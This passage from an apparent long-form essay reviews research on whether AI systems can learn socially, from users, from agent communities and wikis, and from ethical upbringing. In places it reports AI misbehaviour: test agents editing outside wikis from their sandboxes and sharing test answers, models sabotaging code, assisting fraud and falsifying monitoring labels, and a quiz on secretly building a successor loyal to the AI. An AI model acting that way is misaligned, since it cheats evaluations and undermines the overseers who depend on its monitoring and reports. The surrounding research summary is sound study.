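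The solitary agent needed some way to discover that the spheres could be worth visiting, but its failure doesn't show that it needed a community. The expert never corrected the agent or answered it, so a replay of the expert's route would probably have worked as well. The agent learned socially from useful demonstrations, but with very little participation. The evidence about human experts is also thin, because only one person, a member of the research team, played the expert. The tests didn't establish whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or just a path across the ground.

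### Learning a map by copying

In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) asked whether learners who simply copy an expert's movements could also pick up the expert's knowledge of a place. Their simulated learners searched a maze of 100 squares for rewards, with an expert for the first ten episodes and then alone for the next ten. None of the learners tried to work out what the expert wanted or believed.

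Some learners relied on habit, storing only how well each move had turned out on each square. Others also built a map of where each move led and used it to rehearse routes. Each kind came in three versions. One learned alone, one tended to move toward the expert, and one gave extra value to the moves it saw the expert make. Keßler and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each experiment.

While the expert was there, all four social versions collected more reward than the best solitary learner. After the expert left, the performance of the habit learner that had headed for it collapsed, falling below that of a habit learner that had always been alone. It had spent its time on the expert's paths and had learned little about the rest of the maze. The map-building learner that had also headed for the expert kept improving and eventually beat the learners that had copied individual moves. Both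 map-builders that had seen the expert ended with maps more like the expert's than the solitary map-builder's. They also kept their advantage when the starting squares moved.

This happens because following the expert takes the learner to useful parts of the maze, where it gets better data for its map, much of it from its own experience. This gives some support to Heyes's view that culture can spread through general learning abilities and a tendency to attend to others. But no learner in the simulations inferred the expert's beliefs, so the results can't show whether mind-reading would have helped further. The walls also stayed in the same places in both phases.

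### Learning from users after release

Millions of users already tell language models when the models have gone wrong, and several recent projects try to make use of these corrections. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) defines the problem as learning directly from exchanges with users, with no outside source of judgement. Each exchange consists of the conversation so far, the model's reply and the user's next message.

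*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, uses WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It found that about 27 per cent of users' messages retried an earlier request with some feedback, while only about 1 per cent were praise. In one of the paper's methods, a model rewrites its answer to address the user's complaint, and training then makes the new answer more probable than the old one. If a user asks for statistics, for instance, training favours the version that includes them.

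This method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, though the users in that experiment were simulated and only pointed out which step was wrong. For ordinary requests, Jin and colleagues compared the method with having the model rewrite its answers without seeing any feedback. They report that the users' guidance helped, so the gain did not come only from a second attempt. Much of the feedback was poor, so they had to filter the data carefully.

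All these conversations were over before training began. Jin and colleagues had also replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from Meta's model Llama, so a real user's complaint was often about an answer that the model in training had never given. A small experiment in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) came closer to live training. A restaurant-booking bot talked with recruited users, and training on 20 of these conversations raised its combined score by about 5 points.

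The risks become clearer over a longer period. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models do 30 tasks a day and train each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. All 127 runs used simulated users, and some lasted a simulated year. The runs differed in how the system decided which attempts were good enough to learn from.

Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried a separate program that read the user's reaction. One version mistook polite remarks, such as "thanks for trying", for signs of success, and three of its five runs collapsed after one night of training on the resulting lessons. A more careful version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to models given the true results, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of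 the models that judged themselves, because their lessons, though still accurate, were too few.

In a customer-service task, the customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The program classified their reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the examples it passed on as lessons were failures for which customers had thanked the model. Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons strongly tended to end worse (a rank correlation of −0.81). So conversation with users is useful only if they know whether the work is good and say so. Colleagues in a laboratory would usually find out eventually that a measurement was wrong, but a customer who has closed the chat window may not learn of the model's mistake.

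A network can also forget older skills when its weights change to fit new lessons. Kongsilp's models rehearsed their 150 most recent training examples each night, and training changed only a small add-on network, but lessons that covered only some skills still seemed to narrow what the models could do. These models had at most 1.7 billion weights, and larger ones may be less prone to this.

### Slow teachers and hostile ones

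Human feedback is also slow. The Instagram agent received about 290 useful replies a day. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. At the Instagram agent's rate, 44 million replies would take about 400 years. A reply in words can give a learner more information than the result of a game, but the gap is still very large. Krishna and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning can need hundreds of millions of interactions, and that people would give up on the agent long before then. They reduced the problem by first training their agent on questions people had already written, so that it didn't have to learn English by trial and error with strangers.

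Some users will teach a machine badly on purpose. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay from Twitter within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Some of those messages came from a feature that repeated what users typed, so Tay is better evidence of what users will try than of what a machine will learn. On Instagram, paid workers checked every question before the agent posted it. This kept the agent polite, but it was therefore never left to learn manners entirely from the people it met.

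Privacy limits how much of this learning can be shared. Two days after each question, Krishna and colleagues sent people a message explaining the study and how to withdraw their answers, and they did not release the photographs. A company that trains a model on private conversations also risks the model repeating parts of them to someone else. Kongsilp addresses this by keeping both the conversations and the training on the user's own device. Each copy then learns from only one user, which makes good lessons even scarcer. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents avoid much of the problem by adapting through short-term memory while their weights stay fixed, but they lose what they learned when the episode ends.

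### A lifetime of talk beside a training corpus

Even a patient and honest teacher could supply only a tiny amount of language by the standards of pretraining. Suppose that someone hears and speaks 30,000 words a day for 80 years:

30,000 × 365 × 80 ≈ 0.9 billion words

Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model in Jin and colleagues' experiments, on about 15 trillion pieces of text, or roughly 11 trillion words. A teacher talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need about 140,000 years to say that many words. They amount to more than 12,000 lifetimes of conversation. That estimate depends on a guess about how many words of conversation a person has each day, but doubling the guess would still leave more than 6,000 lifetimes.

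WildChat is also small by this measure. Its million conversations average about two and a half turns. Even if every user message were as long as the average opening request, about 725 characters, users' messages would total about 300 million words. This is about a third of one lifetime's talk, or about one word for every 36,000 in Llama's corpus.

With present methods, then, conversation with one family or one laboratory could not replace pretraining. It could still help afterwards, because a model can learn much more from a word of correction than from an average word of text. The Instagram agent more than doubled its model's accuracy with 70,000 mostly short replies. Children also show that a learner can become fluent with far less language than pretraining uses. At 30,000 words a day, a child has heard about 55 million words by age five, and most five-year-olds talk fluently. Having people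 who respond to them may be part of the reason, though Kanzi had such people too and did not become fluent.

A developer could make up for the shortage by pooling messages from many users. If 100 million people each wrote 300 words a day to the same model, their messages would match the size of Llama's corpus in about a year. But the model would talk mostly to strangers, a few turns at a time, while a child spends years with the same few people.

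## What happens when AI systems form communities of their own?

Machines can talk to one another at any hour and much faster than people can, but it is less clear that this conversation would benefit a machine brought up among them. A human community gives a child a shared language, people who correct its mistakes, and techniques that earlier generations improved. Researchers have looked for all of this in groups of AI agents, programs that choose their own actions. They have found shared conventions many times, but much less evidence of correction and improvement.

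### Agreeing on a name

The naming game is a simple model of how a group could come to share a word without anyone in charge. Several agents need a name for the same object, and at first none of them has one. In each round one agent speaks to another:

1. The speaker says a name it remembers, picking at random if it remembers several. If it remembers none, it makes one up.
2. If the listener doesn't know the name, it adds the name to its memory.
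3. If the listener does know the name, both agents keep it and forget any others.

A game with three agents might go like this:

| Round | What happens | A remembers | B remembers | C remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents "wabo" and says it to B | wabo | wabo | nothing |
| 2 | C invents "tiki" and says it to B | wabo | wabo, tiki | tiki |
| 3 | B says "tiki" to C, who knows it | wabo | tiki | tiki |
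| 4 | B says "tiki" to A, who doesn't know it | wabo, tiki | tiki | tiki |
| 5 | A says "tiki" to C, who knows it | tiki | tiki | tiki |

If B had happened to say "wabo" in round 3, the group might have settled on that name instead. No agent is trying to get the whole group to agree, but every success eliminates some rival names.

The Belgian computer scientist Luc Steels developed language games for machines in the 1990s. In his best-known experiment, Talking Heads, pairs of robotic cameras looked at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. In each pair, the speaker chose a shape, found a feature that set it apart, such as being on the left, and said a word for it. The listener guessed which shape it was, and if the guess was wrong, the speaker indicated the right one. So the agents had to develop the distinctions as well as the words. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) describes how later researchers extended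 such games to neural networks, often by giving them a task they could complete only by communicating.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a version of the naming game. Each group had 24 copies of one model. In each game, two copies each chose a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last five games but wasn't told about a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

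Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. Ashery and colleagues traced the reason in a game with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, or about half. After an agent had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, it chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed in its history, an agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this built up until the groups favoured M, a bias that could not have been detected by testing one agent before it had played.

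The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. In similar experiments with people, it took about a quarter of the group. With language models, it took from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. In one case, groups gave up the less favoured letter without any opposition.

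Members of these groups learn which letter the others will choose, which none could work out alone. But the models could already use the alphabet and the concept of scoring points, and a group that agrees on M is no better off than one that agrees on Q.

### A code that began from nothing

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small neural networks by reinforcement learning, without giving them any human words. Each agent had a secret number (0, 1 or 2), which it saw only at the first of ten steps. To earn the full reward, both agents had to act correctly on both numbers. At each step, an agent could stay silent or send one of six signals, which had no meaning at first.

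The agents acted correctly on their partner's number 91 per cent of the time with messages and 33 per cent of the time, the chance rate, without them. Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs separately, and no two pairs developed the same code. When they combined agents from different pairs, the messages did not help on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations the messages made performance worse because the receiver took a signal to mean the wrong number.

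Wu and Xiao relate this to Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Each signal is about something only the sender has seen, but the receiver's success or failure is a public test of whether the sender used it correctly. They take this to support his view that a sign gets its meaning from a practice rather than from its link to an inner state. They add that his examples begin with people who already have a language, whereas their agents built a practice from nothing. They leave open whether the agents follow a rule or only behave as if they do. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) interprets another invented code similarly, treating the partner as the community and the reward as the standard of correctness.

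The point about starting from nothing is more useful, because the first speakers had no teachers either, and this experiment shows two untaught learners developing a code together. It is weaker evidence about private language, because the partner and the researchers could both decode these signals, while nobody else could check the sign used by the man with the diary. The standard of correctness also came largely from the researchers' program, which had access to both numbers and gave the reward. A solitary agent could learn from such a reward, much as a castaway can check his sums with pebbles. The agents also couldn't ask each other for reasons, so they fall well short of what Brandom requires of a speaker.

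The agents did correct themselves in one limited way. Wu and Xiao gave each agent an echo of its own last signal, but a quarter of the time noise replaced the echo with a random signal. They also penalized speaking slightly so that agents would not talk constantly. After a garbled echo, agents were about 12 percentage points more likely to speak than after a clean one, and the effect appeared in all ten training runs. The networks had kept a record of the signal they were going to send, separate from the one that went out. Like repeating a word on a bad telephone line, this repairs the transmission, but the speaker doesn't learn whether it was the right word.

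### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a website modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Its members are mostly personal assistants that run on language models, do jobs for their owners and can keep notes between sessions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by early October, from roughly 185,000 active agents. The site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. Weekly active agents peaked at around 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

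Some of the posts look like teaching. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, quote an agent that had built a tool to turn a doctor's daily medical newsletter into a podcast for the commute. Another post warned that one of 286 shared tools was stealing passwords while disguised as a weather tool. Agents can install such tools, so a good post could change what its readers can do. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) also reports agents sharing security practices and ways of organising their memory, though it does not claim that this is equivalent to human learning.

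The agents showed much less sign of being pupils. Chen and colleagues found about nine statements for every question, and *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) found about eleven in a smaller sample. In Chen and colleagues' data, 7 per cent of comments replied to another comment, compared with 30 to 50 per cent on Reddit. The average number of comments per post fell from 32 to fewer than two within three weeks. Chen and colleagues say they cannot measure whether any agent learned anything.

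Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, checked whether agents' later posts showed signs of learning, using a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. If agents learned from approval, their later posts should have become more like their popular posts and less like their unpopular ones. Any such shift was no larger than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's later posts more like it. When the researchers asked on the site who the influential members were, the agents could not agree and often referred to things that didn't exist. Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers of agents and frequent contact are not enough to produce socialisation.

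*MoltNet* (2026), which covers about 148,000 agents, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It reports that agents respond to upvotes, move towards their communities' norms and enforce those norms on others. Chen and colleagues also noticed some enforcement, such as agents calling bland, insincere posters "LinkedIn Molty". The studies may be measuring different things, since an agent could learn what a group disapproves of while still writing about its usual subjects. That is only a guess, and for now the evidence on whether Moltbook changes its members is mixed.

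It is also hard to know how much of this behaviour comes from machines. An owner can tell an agent what to post, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that discussions of machine consciousness might come from people who noticed that such posts attract attention. The paper tries to distinguish human-directed posts from the agents' own by their timing, because agents visit the site on a regular schedule unless human instructions interrupt it.

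### Notes for strangers

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which the tests ran. The test consisted of timed questions about public statistics. Agents that had reached the later questions posted those questions and their answers on the wikis so that others taking the same test could prepare. Nobody had told them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so it could pass information to later agents only through the wikis.

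De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, could see both what each agent wrote and what it could have read first. They found that agents mostly copied what they could read, roughly in proportion to how common it was. A page that took up a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the agents that joined an existing page. The 1,201 usernames in the main analysis were made from only 256 different pieces, such as "Scout" and "Helper", used 4,128 times in total. When the usual wording on a page differed from the usual wording in recent edits elsewhere, newcomers followed the page 72 per cent of the time.

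For wording, De Marzo and colleagues describe the rule with a formula. If two forms compete, such as "confirmed" and "CONFIRMED", the probability that an agent writes form A is

P(A) = a + (1 − a − b) × (share of A on the page)

Here *a* is the chance of writing A on a page where everyone else has written B, and *b* is the chance of the reverse. If both are 0.1 and 70 per cent of the examples on the page are A, the next agent writes A with a probability of 0.66. The values of *a* and *b* reflect habits the model already had. An agent that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 per cent of the time. For terms that agents had coined on the wiki, both values were close to zero, so the first agents to use a term had a lot of influence. None of the agents remembered how things were done before, as somebody in a human group usually does.

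Simulated agents that copied in this way, with no preference for better options, reproduced most of the patterns in the record. This shows that a group can organise itself without much understanding of what it is doing, but not that the real agents copied everything blindly. They had no reason to be selective about how to write "confirmed", because no way of writing it is better than another. They did have a reason to be selective about test answers, but the study measured how agents chose pages, names and wording, not whether later agents got better marks.

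### When a group does worse than its members

Copying can also lead a group to a position that its members would not have chosen. De Marzo was also the lead author of an experiment on this. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others currently supported and then chose for itself, with no memory of earlier steps. The researchers tried nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, and one formula fitted nearly all the results:

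P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number *m* is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, *h* is the model's own leaning towards A, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks A about 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group supports B, it picks A only about 4 per cent of the time, so the group stays with B even though every member leans slightly towards A. With a stronger leaning, such as *h* = 0.4, the group would drift to A.

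The share of opinion pairs for which a group can get stuck like this was more than 60 per cent for Google's Gemma 3, 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, and the group kept its new opinion after those agents were removed. But when the choice was between renewable energy and other sources, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers call a stuck group "misaligned", which here means only that its opinion is the opposite of the one its members lean towards, not that the opinion is harmful.

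In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which the agents acted as business consultants or software developers. The teams achieved more of the business goals but followed their models' trained ethical standards less closely. An agent with a small part of the job tended to think only about that part and lose sight of the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. Majority-following was not the main explanation. People in large organisations make the same mistakes. But correction is one of the main things a child gets from a community, and these teams provided too little of it.

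### Is there cumulative culture among machines?

Homing pigeons meet Mesoudi and Thornton's standard for cumulative culture because their routes improve as they pass from bird to bird. No one has shown the same for most of the AI agents described so far. The letter-choosing agents and the wiki agents passed things on, but the things they are known to have passed on did not improve. The tools on Moltbook are more promising because a tool can improve from one version to the next, but counting posts and comments can't show whether any did.

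Talking to other agents seldom changes a language model's weights, so what an agent learns from its neighbours lasts only as long as its notes or the pages it has written on. *TerraLingua* (2026) accepts this limit but argues that cumulative culture can still arise, provided that agents leave lasting objects behind and new generations can learn from them accurately. It describes a simulated world designed to meet these conditions. The argument is reasonable, since people also keep much of their culture in books and tools. But each new agent still starts from the same model and can build only on what it reads.

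*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) trains the lessons into the models' weights. Several models propose solutions to problems, and a solution enters a shared memory only if all the model's peers judge it correct. The models then train on the selected solutions, and the cycle begins again. Their performance on four reasoning tests rose over repeated cycles. This system selects solutions, which simple copying does not, and is probably the closest language models have come to the standard set by the pigeons. However, a single model can also improve by practising on checked answers, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did, so the gains are evidence for the value of the group only if they exceed what a model would achieve by practising alone.

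Agents that have never seen human text provide a cleaner test of what a group adds, though their worlds are much simpler. *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) places agents in a world with a nourishing plant, a weed that crowds it out and some wild food. When wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to future rewards, small groups learned to water the good plant and clear the weed. In larger groups this broke down because some agents ate crops that others had tended. Farming became stable again once the simulation let successful behaviour spread between generations, but this happened by cloning agents, which is more like biological inheritance than teaching.

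*A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (2026) studies something closer to teaching. Its agents try to infer the hidden causes of what they observe, and they can share their current estimates. Under some conditions, a group that communicates selectively can learn what most isolated agents cannot. So a community of machines can help its members learn, at least in a small world, though what they learn there is far from a language or a science.

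A stronger test would use the design of the pigeon experiment. Researchers could give a group of agents a difficult task with a checkable result, such as designing a bridge in a simulator. They would regularly replace the oldest member with a newcomer that could learn only from the others and from what earlier members had left behind. For comparison, some agents would work alone with the same total computation, and another group would lose its records at every replacement. If the first group kept improving over many generations and beat both, and if no newcomer could invent the group's best designs alone, that would be good evidence of cumulative culture. With language models, the task would have to be new enough that the answer was not in their training text, and the agents would have to work without human help.

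Machines already contribute to human cumulative culture. Within days of the AI-written disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, two researchers posted simpler proofs, and future models will probably learn from all of them. A culture that machines sustained among themselves would be different. Even if language models passed the bridge test, the first generation would have learned to think from human writing. Testing whether machines can do without a human upbringing would require founders more like Wu and Xiao's agents, which began with six meaningless signals and learned to use them to communicate a number to each other.

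## Can a machine learn ethics from a community?

Children learn from their community how to treat people as well as how to talk to them. If machines could learn ethics the same way, developers would not have to write a complete list of what a machine should do or avoid, which nobody has managed to write for people either.

The idea that people become good before they can explain goodness goes back at least to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he compared virtues with crafts. People become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building. A child shares its toys at first because a parent insists, and later from habit. Aristotle thought that a good upbringing also teaches people to take pleasure in the right things and to be pained by the wrong ones. He told his audience that they needed good habits before they could profit from lectures on ethics, because habits supply the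 starting points for reasoning about it. McDowell's idea of second nature owes much to this account.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave communities a larger role in learning ethics. He imagined an adult who pays a child in sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, it has every reason to cheat if it can get away with it. But the child may come to value things that only games like chess offer, such as a certain kind of analytical skill, and cheating would not get it those. MacIntyre called these goods "internal" to a practice, by which he meant a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Newcomers have to accept those standards, and correction from people who know them, before they can judge well for themselves. Practices belong to traditions, which MacIntyre saw as long arguments about what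 is worth pursuing, and members have to learn a tradition before they can criticise it.

A machine that learns by reinforcement is in much the same position as the child rewarded with sweets. So one way to judge a proposed upbringing is to see how the machine behaves when the rewards stop.

### Truth in the nursery

Collins has the most detailed account of what a language model's upbringing leaves out. It builds on his three stages of socialisation:

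1. In the primary stage, at home, carers name the same things in the same way every time. The rattle is always "rattle" and never "dog".
2. From this the baby learns that the world is stable and that some descriptions of it are right. This is its first idea of truth.
3. So learning a language is learning to tell the truth, and telling the truth is the first step towards a moral sense.
4. The secondary stage, when the child learns to read at school, and the tertiary stage both rely on this moral groundwork. Scientists, for example, can only work together if they report honestly to one another.
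5. A language model starts with written language, most of the way through the secondary stage, and has nothing that corresponds to the first.
6. Its developers then try to make up for this by having people judge its answers. Collins calls this "retrospective socialisation" and describes the programmers as surrogate parents.

Collins says that the first two steps are speculation. He offers the theory to explain why ChatGPT made things up. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books as his. One did not exist as far as he could tell, one had the wrong title and date, and two were altered titles of other people's books. He concluded that ChatGPT did not know what truth is. His remedy is to raise a machine in a family once it can follow speech and recognise objects well enough. Researchers once tried to raise the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim this way, and he thinks computers are more promising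 pupils than apes.

Consistent naming probably matters less than Collins suggests. Bilingual children hear two names for nearly everything and still learn what truth is. The Nicaraguan homesigners grew up without a conventional name for anything, but they had jobs and friends, which would be hard without a sense of truth, though nobody seems to have tested their honesty directly. A liar also needs the concept of truth, so having it doesn't make anyone truthful.

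In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. Falsifying a label normally requires some idea of the correct label, whereas inventing a book title may come from being unable to tell what is true. Collins was right that socialisation after the fact would not be foolproof, but his explanation is less secure, because people raised by good carers also commit fraud.

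A referee objected that a newer ChatGPT no longer attributed invented books to him. Collins replied that if developers had really solved the problem, their method would be worth knowing because it would also reveal something about human socialisation. That is fair, and it means we should have less confidence in his theory if models become reliably honest without anything like a child's early socialisation.

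### Buying medicine instead of stealing it

An older proposal was to teach machines through stories. *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (Riedl, 2016) defined "machine enculturation" as instilling social norms, customs, values and etiquette into computers. Because humanity has no user manual for a computer to scan, Riedl suggested using fiction, in which characters act out the values of their culture in situations ranging from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. He recognized that this would be difficult because writers leave out what their readers already know. A news report of a bank robbery describes what was unusual about it, so a machine that read only such reports would never learn how robberies usually go.

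In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl describe Quixote, a system that put a simple version of the idea into practice. Its agent lives in a small simulated town and has to bring medicine home from the pharmacy. Stealing takes fewer steps than buying, so an agent rewarded only for getting home with the medicine has an incentive to steal. The researchers wrote 213 stories of acceptable trips and combined them into a branching tree of events. The agent earned up to 10 points each time it moved on to the next event in a story, with more points for events that occurred in more of the stories, and lost a point for anything else.

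After 200,000 practice runs, the story-trained agent got a prescription, withdrew money, bought the medicine and went home. If no doctor would give it a prescription, it bought a weaker medicine that didn't need one. People who watched replays compared it with an agent rewarded only for bringing medicine home. They found the story-trained agent more humanlike in 74 of 108 comparisons and the other agent more humanlike in 20.

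Harrison and colleagues then deleted one event at a time from the tree. Most deletions did no harm, but when they removed withdrawing money, or buying either kind of medicine, the agent went back to stealing. It had learned which steps earned rewards, but it had no objection to theft that would keep it from stealing when those rewards stopped. MacIntyre's child would have done the same in its first weeks of playing chess.

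### Raising a model

Language models have since read far more stories than any researcher could write. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that they read them in the wrong way. Pretraining gives a model its skills along with a jumble of values from everyone who wrote the text, and post-training then adds good conduct on top, like "lipstick on a pig". They propose five changes to the pretraining text, so that a model would acquire skills and values together:

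| Change | Present practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single first-person view | Text comes from countless writers | A narrator mentions reading *Moby Dick* today, and the novel follows |
| Lived experience | Facts arrive without context | The narrator reads about a scientist who faked data and sees how one lie required more |
| Social interaction | The model observes other people's conversations | A grandfather says that kindness brings kindness, and the narrator agrees |
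| Lessons in order | Developers shuffle the text | Definitions of honesty come first, then historical cases of corruption, then dilemmas in medicine and law |
| Early commitment to values | Values come after pretraining | The lessons on honesty begin with the first text the model reads |

The first four examples come from Aydin and colleagues. They give none for the fifth change, which they say follows from the others.

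There is too much text for people to rewrite, so existing models would do it. Aydin and colleagues expect the new model to hold its teacher's values more deeply than the teacher does, because it would have learned every skill together with those values. They have not tested this, and the new model might just as easily absorb its teacher's faults more deeply.

The proposal also takes less from child-rearing than its name suggests. The grandfather in the text says the same thing no matter how the model would have replied. A real grandfather would notice a sulky answer, or see the child being unkind an hour later and bring the subject up again. In Aristotle's account, the child acts and other people respond. A model that predicts the script of someone else's childhood is learning from records, though perhaps better ones than it has now.

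### What a model reads about machines

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) have since tried a simpler way of putting values into pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained four language models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents, such as news articles and film plots. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved badly at important moments, and in the other's they behaved well.

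The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of tempting situations. In one, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not in others. These are the percentages of harmful choices:

| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
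|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9 | 6 |

The last column shows that the models had not simply memorised answers. Adding good examples had a larger effect than removing bad ones. The difference remained after the researchers gave all the models the same post-training.

Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit. This also counts against Aydin and colleagues, since a model may not need to learn values from the start of training. The model that had read extra stories of bad AI behaved better after post-training than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target. If so, keeping bad examples out of early training isn't obviously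 the best approach.

The experiment is limited because the models only chose between two written options. Choosing well in a quiz is much easier than behaving well through a long task in which nobody points out the temptations.

Pretraining also affects how answers are scored in post-training, because the reward models that score them usually start out as pretrained language models themselves. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama and on Google's Gemma differ in how much they favor agency (roughly, getting ahead) over communion (getting along with others), and that training on people's preferences does not easily remove the difference. So Collins's surrogate parents are helped by reward models that bring biases from their own pretraining.

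### Principles and examples

Developers also write their values down, Anthropic in a constitution for Claude and OpenAI in a document called the Model Spec. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the revised answers.

In May 2026 Anthropic described an additional training stage, between pretraining and post-training, in which a model is trained on many documents that discuss its principles and the reasons for them. In one demonstration, two models were trained on the same examples of cheese preferences, but one had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Each model then generalised beyond cheese in line with the explanation in its documents.

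Examples alone could not have taught this difference, because the same choices of cheese fit both explanations, just as Ann's sums fit both plus and quus. A written reason can favour one rule over another. It can also discourage a model from doing something that people do all the time, such as flattering one another, and outsiders can read the reason and object to it.

Principles also have a weakness, because they don't cover every case and can conflict with each other. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set one principle against another. They found thousands of cases in which a specification contradicted itself or was open to more than one interpretation. A nurse giving a family bad news also has to balance honesty against kindness. She has probably watched other nurses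 do it, and what she learned from them would be hard to put into a rule.

Describing a rule is also a weak substitute for showing it in use. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a charter with seven rules for choosing which trading ship to send on a route. Models read about all seven rules and then trained on examples that demonstrated only five. They learned those five very well, but reading about the other two did not teach them reliably. One model followed those two 53 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for a version that had never read about the charter. A second model improved only from 26 to 37 per cent. The reading material had included worked examples of the two rules, and when the researchers replaced these with descriptions, the gains shrank.

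### Working out a strange group's rules

No constitution can cover the customs of every office and online forum. A machine that joins such a group needs normative competence, the ability to find out the group's norms and act on them, including norms it has never encountered.

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that groups sort nearly everything people do into acceptable and unacceptable, and that members enforce the sorting, often in small ways such as silence or leaving someone out. Many norms, such as dress codes, make no direct difference to anyone's welfare. Hadfield and her colleagues call these "silly rules". They may still be useful, because people can see every day whether the group enforces its rule about ties, and this suggests whether it would enforce a rule about theft.

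Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a related theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They think people mostly decide what to do by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this one. People answer by completing a familiar pattern, much as a language model completes a sentence, and other people's approval and disapproval shape these patterns. If this is right, language models already have roughly the right mechanism for learning manners, and the difficulty is giving them the right experience.

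*Reading the Room*, which Hadfield co-wrote, tests whether they can learn from such experience:

1. Three agents discuss difficult exam questions. Two of them follow a hidden norm, such as including a smiley face or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". The third is a newcomer who doesn't know about it.
2. If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the others share their reasoning. If not, they reply only "No response."
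3. The newcomer mostly watches at first, and takes part more and more over 50 questions.

The newcomer was a small model that did much better on the questions when it could see the others' reasoning, which gave it an incentive to fit in. The 48 norms were arbitrary so that it could not have learned them in pretraining.

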